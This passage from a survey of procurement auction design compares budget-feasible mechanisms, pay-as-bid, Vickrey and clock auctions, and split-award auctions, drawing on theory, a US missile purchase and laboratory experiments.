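|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Additive | Fixed (1/272 if every item is affordable on its own) | Always | Quick |
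| XOS | No savings | Fixed (1/100 if every item is affordable on its own) | Always | Quick with a capped demand oracle |
| XOS | Any | 1/64 | On average | Quick with a demand oracle |
| XOS | Any | 1/145 | Always | Needs exact answers to harder problems |
| Diminishing returns | Any | 1/48, minus a quarter of the value of the most valuable supplier's stock | Always | Quick with a demand oracle |
| Sub-additive | Any | Of order 1/log *k* for *k* suppliers | Always | Needs exact answers to harder problems |

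In rows where payments stay within the budget only on average, truthful bidding is also best only on average over the coin flips. In the other rows, it is best for every outcome.

The mechanism for diminishing returns is the simplest for suppliers. The buyer approaches those in the buying group in a fixed order, offers each *B*/*T* for every unit of value its items would add, and buys the set that is most profitable for that supplier. The buyer stops when the next supplier's whole stock could take the total above the target. With the numbers in the example, A would sell both its items for 90, and the buyer would then stop because B's stock of 7 would bring the total to 16. Large suppliers can therefore leave much of the target unfilled. The guarantee is meaningful only if every supplier's stock is worth less than a twelfth of the benchmark.

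When the buyer's values are sub-additive, the approximation ratio is worse if each supplier holds several different items than if each holds only one. For the one-item case, Neogi and colleagues reached a ratio of order log log *n*.

The same mechanisms also give a guarantee against the original benchmark. If the buyer can afford each item on its own, it can choose the target at random from a list in which each value is twice the one before. One of the values will be about right, and the ratio is of order log *m*, where *m* is the largest number of items any supplier owns. This guarantee holds for XOS values, whereas Chan and Chen's logarithmic guarantee required that one supplier's units not affect the value of another's.

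### Dealers and payments without bids

A buyer's value for a set of items often depends on what it can do with them. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Dealers* (Chan and Chen, 2016) studies a dealer who buys with a fixed budget and resells to consumers who want at most one item each. The dealer knows what each item is worth to each consumer, but not what it costs the supplier. The dealer must set resale prices so that each consumer gets the item they like best at those prices, or nothing if no item is worth its price to them.

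Suppose one consumer values item X at 10 and item Y at 8, and another values X at 8 and has no use for Y. The dealer can earn 10 with X alone and 8 with Y alone. To sell both, it must charge no more than 8 for X so that the second consumer will buy it, and no more than 6 for Y so that the first does not prefer X. The two items together therefore bring in at most 14, less than the 18 obtained by adding what each earns alone. Chan and Chen prove that the dealer's best revenue is always sub-additive, and design a fast, universally truthful mechanism whose ratio is of order (log *m*)²(log *n*)² for *m* suppliers and *n* consumers.

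Each supplier in Chan and Chen's model has only one item, and they leave suppliers with several units as an open problem. Neogi and colleagues' last guarantee covers a dealer who buys several items from each supplier, because the dealer's resale revenue is sub-additive, but it holds only if the dealer can calculate its best resale revenue exactly. Chan and Chen's mechanism doesn't require that calculation, and the best revenue is hard even to approximate closely.

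Work from 2026 mostly studies simpler suppliers. *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (2026) changes the buyer's objective but still treats each supplier as either in or out. *Compensation Design* replaces bids with a payment rule announced by the buyer, so suppliers don't have to state a cost for every combination. Each supplier then decides whether to take part. When this is their only choice, the rule gives each participant a share of the budget equal to the share of total value that would be lost without it. If values have diminishing returns and no supplier's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, any outcome in which no supplier wants to change its decision is worth at least 47 per cent of the best affordable purchase. Such an outcome always exists, but finding one can be computationally hard.

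For suppliers who choose among combinations of actions, the paper gives randomised payment rules whose loss grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. It also proves that no rule can do better in general, even with one supplier and additive values. Neogi and colleagues find the same order of loss against the original benchmark when every item is affordable on its own.

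## How truthful auctions compare with pay-as-bid and split-award auctions

In most procurement auctions, the buyer pays the winner what it asked. *At What Cost?* says the most common format for public tenders is a sealed auction in which the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid. When suppliers hold several units, this becomes pay-as-bid pricing, in which the buyer accepts the cheapest offers until the order is full and pays the stated price for each.

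Under pay-as-bid pricing, a supplier that bids its true costs earns nothing, so it has to guess how far above cost it can bid. Suppose B and C offer their units at cost in the five-unit order. A does best to ask just under 22 for each of two units, because the cheapest replacement is B's third unit at 22. A then earns just under 20, about what it earned by withholding its third unit under a uniform price. Pay-as-bid pricing therefore does not remove supply reduction. It also makes mistakes more likely, because if A asks 23 for a unit, it loses the sale to a unit that costs B 22.

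If A does not know its rivals' costs, it has to weigh a higher price against a lower chance of selling. Engelmann and Grimm derive the best bids for two buyers competing for two units, and the same reasoning applies to two suppliers competing to sell two units. Suppose each supplier's unit cost is constant and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the maximum price is 100. Each supplier should then ask the midpoint between its cost and 100 for each unit, so a supplier with a cost of 40 would ask 70. The buyer pays 133 on average for the two units, the same as with truthful bids and Vickrey payments. In this simple case, a buyer can save money by changing the payment rule only if suppliers do not bid as the theory predicts.

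### Shares fixed in advance

In a split-award auction, the buyer divides the order among several suppliers even if one of them could fill it. The simplest version announces the shares beforehand, such as 70 per cent for the lowest bidder and 30 per cent for the next. *Split-Award Auctions* (Chaturvedi, Katok and Beil, 2019) describes a buyer of printed labels for canned food that used three suppliers for three years. The suppliers competed again at each of the six to twelve label changes a year, often for shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Such a buyer wants to be protected if one supplier fails and to keep the others in business.

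Fixed shares weaken competition because a supplier that comes second or third still sells something. With four suppliers and costs equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a supplier with a cost of 20 should bid 40 if the lowest bidder gets everything. If the shares are 40, 35 and 25 per cent, it should bid about 68. The buyer's expected payment per unit is

Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *m*(*Q<sub>m</sub>* − *Q*<sub>*m*+1</sub>)*μ*<sub>*m*+1</sub>,

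where *Q<sub>m</sub>* is the share of the *m*-th lowest bidder and *μ<sub>m</sub>* is the average of the *m*-th lowest cost. After the last supplier, the next share is zero and the next cost is the highest possible one. Here the average costs are 20, 40, 60 and 80, so the payment is 2 + 12 + 60 = 74, compared with 40 if one supplier gets the whole order.

The buyer can also use a descending clock to make truthful bidding best when the shares are fixed. When the first of the four suppliers leaves, the other three each secure 25 per cent of the order at the current price. When the second leaves, the remaining two each secure another 10 per cent at the new price, and when the third leaves, the last supplier secures another 5 per cent in the same way. These are threshold payments, so each supplier does best to leave when the price reaches its cost. In theory, the buyer pays the same on average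 as with sealed pay-as-bid offers.

Chaturvedi and colleagues tested this with 560 participants, mostly master's students, who acted as suppliers in groups of four. Each took part in 40 auctions, against new, randomly chosen rivals each time. The table shows results for sealed pay-as-bid offers. The predictions differ slightly from the formula's values because they use the costs drawn in the experiment.

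| Shares (%) | Predicted payment per unit | Actual payment per unit | Auctions in which no supplier got less than one with a higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.7 | 32.9 | 87% |
| 50–50 | 61.8 | 50.9 | 89% |
| 50–25–25 | 70.7 | 60.5 | 73% |
| 40–35–25 | 75.3 | 62.8 | 44% |
| Equal thirds | 80.9 | 74.5 | 70% |

With shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the truthful clock auction cost the buyer 76.5, or 22 per cent more than sealed offers. This is strong evidence against assuming that a truthful auction is cheapest for the buyer. But sealed offers saved money because suppliers bid lower than was in their own interest, and the shares often did not follow the order of suppliers' costs.

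The saving also depended on the distribution of costs. In further auctions, where most suppliers had either low or high costs, the average payment with equal thirds was 94.0, slightly above the predicted 92.9. Chaturvedi and colleagues explain both results by regret. A supplier that loses a profitable order wishes it had bid less, and one that wins easily wishes it had asked for more. The second regret matters more when several suppliers win.

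A buyer that must use several suppliers usually pays least by giving the lowest bidder as much of the order as its own rules allow, then the next lowest, and so on. Chaturvedi and colleagues prove this for regular cost distributions. But when suppliers' costs cluster in a low and a high group, buying from one more supplier can reduce the payment. With three equal shares, a low-cost supplier has little reason to bid lower than it must to avoid last place. In an experiment, the average payment fell from 94.0 to 91.3 when half of the third share went to the fourth supplier.

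### Bids for part of the order and for all of it

Some buyers decide whether to split an order only after seeing the bids. Each of two suppliers states one price for the whole order and another for half, and the buyer compares the lower price for the whole with the sum of the two prices for half. Anton and Yao (1992), in *Coordination in Split Award Auctions*, note that either supplier can prevent a split by asking a very high price for half. Because each has this veto, the suppliers coordinate on a price that does not vary with their private costs.

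Suppose two suppliers can each make the whole order for 200 or half of it for 80, and both know this. If the buyer refuses to split the order, competition brings the price down to 200. If the buyer is willing to split it, both suppliers can ask 120 for half and 240 for the whole, and each earns 40 from the split. A supplier that asked slightly less than 240 for the whole order would win it all but earn less than 40. The buyer therefore pays 240 for an order that costs 160 to make. Anton and Yao (1989), in *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation*, likewise find that when suppliers know each other's costs, equilibria with a split are strongly collusive but efficient in production.

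Suppliers can still coordinate on the price of a split when their costs are private, but the buyer may gain from allowing one. In an example from *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* (Anton, Brusco and Lopomo, 2009), with the numbers multiplied by 100, a supplier's cost for the whole order is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Supplying half the order costs 20 less than half of that amount. Suppliers with costs above some threshold all ask the same price for half, while those below it compete for the whole order. Any threshold from 120 to 200 is an equilibrium. At 120, the price for half is 80 and the buyer pays 158 on average, less than the 167 it would pay if it refused to split. At 160, the price for half is 100 and the buyer pays 178 on average. The low-cost suppliers earn most at 160, so the buyer cannot count on the cheaper equilibrium. It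 can rule out the more expensive splits by refusing to pay more than 80 for half.

Anton and colleagues also obtained the full set of bids from three annual rounds of a US missile purchase. Both suppliers offered volume discounts. In the first year, supplier A asked 80 million dollars for 14 per cent of the missiles and 404 million for all of them, a unit price 31 per cent lower. The buyer split the order every year, although one supplier always offered the whole order for less:

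| Year | Cheapest bid for the whole order ($ million) | Shares of A and B (%) | Price of the split ($ million) | Extra cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403.9 | 86 and 14 | 500.0 | 96.1 |
| 2 | 480.3 | 66 and 34 | 547.6 | 67.2 |
| 3 | 381.5 | 43 and 57 | 428.0 | 46.4 |

The buyer evidently valued having two suppliers. In the model, suppliers who know this can each charge the buyer the full value of the split. If a split is worth an extra 10 to the buyer, each supplier can ask 10 more for its part, and the buyer pays 20 more for a benefit worth 10.

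By the third year, every split on offer cost between 428.0 and 429.6 million, which is consistent with the suppliers coordinating. Officials had told the researchers they feared the suppliers were gaming the auction. But the evidence comes from one purchase, and costs were changing too. Supplier B had made far fewer missiles than A before the first round, so it may have bid cautiously at first and more confidently later.

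### How much production cost can rise

Two papers from 2026 study how far the equilibrium cost of production can exceed the lowest possible cost when suppliers do not bid truthfully. *At What Cost?*, published in November, covers auctions for a single unit in which the lowest bidder wins and is paid its bid. Each supplier knows its own cost and the distributions of the others' costs. The equilibria mentioned earlier, in which costs hardly affect who wins, remain possible no matter how many low-cost suppliers take part.

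They require a buyer that will pay any price. If the buyer rejects bids above the highest possible cost, a known result for selling auctions carries over exactly, and the ratio is at most 1 + (*R* − 1)/*e*², where *R* is the highest possible cost divided by the lowest. The buyer can improve this guarantee by setting a lower limit and, if no bid meets it, buying from an outside source at the highest possible cost.

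| *R* | Worst ratio with no limit on bids | Limit at the highest possible cost | Best fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.22 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 100 | 14.4 | 4.14 |

With costs between 10 and 100, the best limit is about 60. For large *R*, the worst ratio grows roughly as √*R*/*e*. Under a mild condition, it still grows at least in proportion to √*R* even if the limit is secret or random. A second-price auction would have a ratio of 1 if bids were truthful.

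Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026), in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, published in March, study a buyer that wants to spread work among suppliers. Their main application is blockchain networks, which pay many independent computers to do calculations and do not want to depend on one of them. The job is divisible, each supplier has a constant unit cost, and any supplier could do all of it. A supplier that bids *b<sub>i</sub>* receives the share

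*b<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−*α*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *b<sub>j</sub>*<sup>−*α*</sup>,

and a higher *α* gives more of the work to the lowest bidder.

Suppose two suppliers could do the whole job for 10 and 20, and *α* is 2. If they bid truthfully, they receive 80 and 20 per cent of the work, and the job costs 12 instead of 10. With *n* suppliers and *α* of at least 1, the ratio of this cost to the lowest possible cost is at most 1 + (*n*/*α*)<sup>1/*α*</sup>. For 16 suppliers and an *α* of 4, this bound is 2.41, but the actual worst case is about 1.48.

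The allocation is monotone, so paying suppliers by the integral formula makes truthful bids best, but the buyer pays a lot. In the example with two suppliers, the payments total 38.8, compared with 20 in a second-price auction for the whole job. The threshold payments are large because a supplier keeps some share of the work however high it bids. The buyer can reduce these payments by setting a maximum bid. Suppliers can gain by entering under several names.

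Garimidi and colleagues therefore also consider paying each supplier its own bid for its share of the work. They assume that suppliers know one another's costs, perhaps from earlier auctions with public bids. The auction then has a single equilibrium if *α* is greater than *n*/(*n* − 1), and no supplier gets more than 1 − 1/*α* of the work. The ratio cannot exceed the highest cost divided by the lowest.

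The paper gives an upper bound of 1.4 on the ratio for 16 suppliers, an *α* of 4 and costs that differ by at most a factor of two. But its own equilibrium conditions give a ratio of about 1.66 when one supplier's cost is half that of each of the other fifteen. The 1.4 figure is correct for two suppliers.

Garimidi and colleagues propose a contest to remove the gain from bidding under false names. The buyer announces a reward for the whole job, and suppliers pay for shares of both the work and the reward, in proportion to their bids. The ratio is at most (*γ* + 3)/4, where *γ* is the reward divided by the lowest cost. A larger reward spreads the work more evenly but raises the cost of doing it. A supplier can lose money if its rivals bid more than it expected.

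We can learn little from these results about suppliers with limited capacity or rising marginal costs. In the March paper, splitting the job raises the cost of production unless the suppliers' costs are equal, but the cheapest way to fill the five-unit order is to split it. The November paper leaves open the problem of buying several units from suppliers with limited capacity.

### Testing the case for each rule

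Truthful auctions should be easy to bid in, because a supplier needs to know only its own costs. In Engelmann and Grimm's experiment, students bid closer to their true values in the open version than in the sealed one. The students were buying, so a bid above a student's value corresponds to a supplier asking less than its cost. In Ausubel's clock auction, 71 per cent of the higher bids that the experimenters could observe were within one point of the student's value, on a scale of 0 to 100. In the sealed Vickrey auction, only 40 per cent were that close, and another 40 per cent were too high by more than a point. A buyer that wants bids to reveal costs has good reason to prefer the clock, although it does not reveal the winners' lowest costs. Pay-as-bid offers reveal less about costs, and a coordinated price for half an order reveals almost nothing about either supplier.

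Truthful bids should also direct the order to the right suppliers. In the experiment, the clock did this best once the students had some practice. These are the results for the last five of the ten auctions that each pair played:

| Rule | Units won by the bidder with the higher value | Value lost, as a share of the greatest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ausubel's clock | 91% | 0.8% |
| Sealed Vickrey | 88% | 11.1% |
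| Pay-as-bid | 86% | 4.5% |
| Sealed uniform price | 82% | 12.9% |
| Open uniform price | 76% | 25.9% |

Measured by value lost, the clock auction was significantly better than the pay-as-bid auction and both uniform-price auctions, but the sealed Vickrey auction was not. Each rule was tested with only nine or ten pairs of bidders, and two-person selling auctions are a limited guide to procurement with many suppliers. Hailu and Thoyer (2007) used simulated bidders to study the same three payment rules in *Designing multi-unit multiple bid auctions*. *What Format for Multi-Unit Multiple-Bid Auctions?*, a similar simulation of procurement, found that uniform, pay-as-bid and Vickrey auctions performed about equally well at most levels of competition. When competition was weak, their performance differed, and which did best depended on how similar the bidders were.

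Pay-as-bid makes payments easy for suppliers to check. The label buyer could explain its auction by saying that a lower bid wins more volume, whereas the truthful payments for Garimidi and colleagues' shares require numerical approximation. VCG payments for identical units are much simpler, because they are sums of displaced rival offers. However, choosing a bid under pay-as-bid can still be hard. Engelmann and Grimm's students should have made two identical bids under this rule, but only 12 per cent of the pairs of bids were identical. In nearly half, the gap was at least 40 per cent of the best bid. Familiarity with the rule did not solve the problem, since the gap widened with practice in five of the nine pairs of students.

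Budgeting is also simpler under pay-as-bid, because the buyer pays the sum of the accepted bids. VCG payments also depend on rejected offers, and can exceed what the order is worth to the buyer. But a buyer that plans its budget before the auction has to predict the bids under either rule. When Chaturvedi and colleagues divided the order into shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the average payment was 2 per cent above the prediction in the clock auction and 17 per cent below it in the sealed-bid auction. When costs clustered in two groups and one supplier won the whole order, the buyer paid 46 per cent less than predicted in the sealed-bid auction.

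Software can help suppliers decide what to bid in auctions where truthful bids are not best. *A smart market for industrial procurement with capacity constraints* (2005) proposes an auction for several products in which the buyer recalculates the cheapest allocation as bids arrive, and suppliers can revise their offers in response. A program suggests each supplier's most profitable bid, assuming the other bids stay the same. The paper proves an upper limit on the winning bids, but only for suppliers with constant unit costs that are alike in certain respects.
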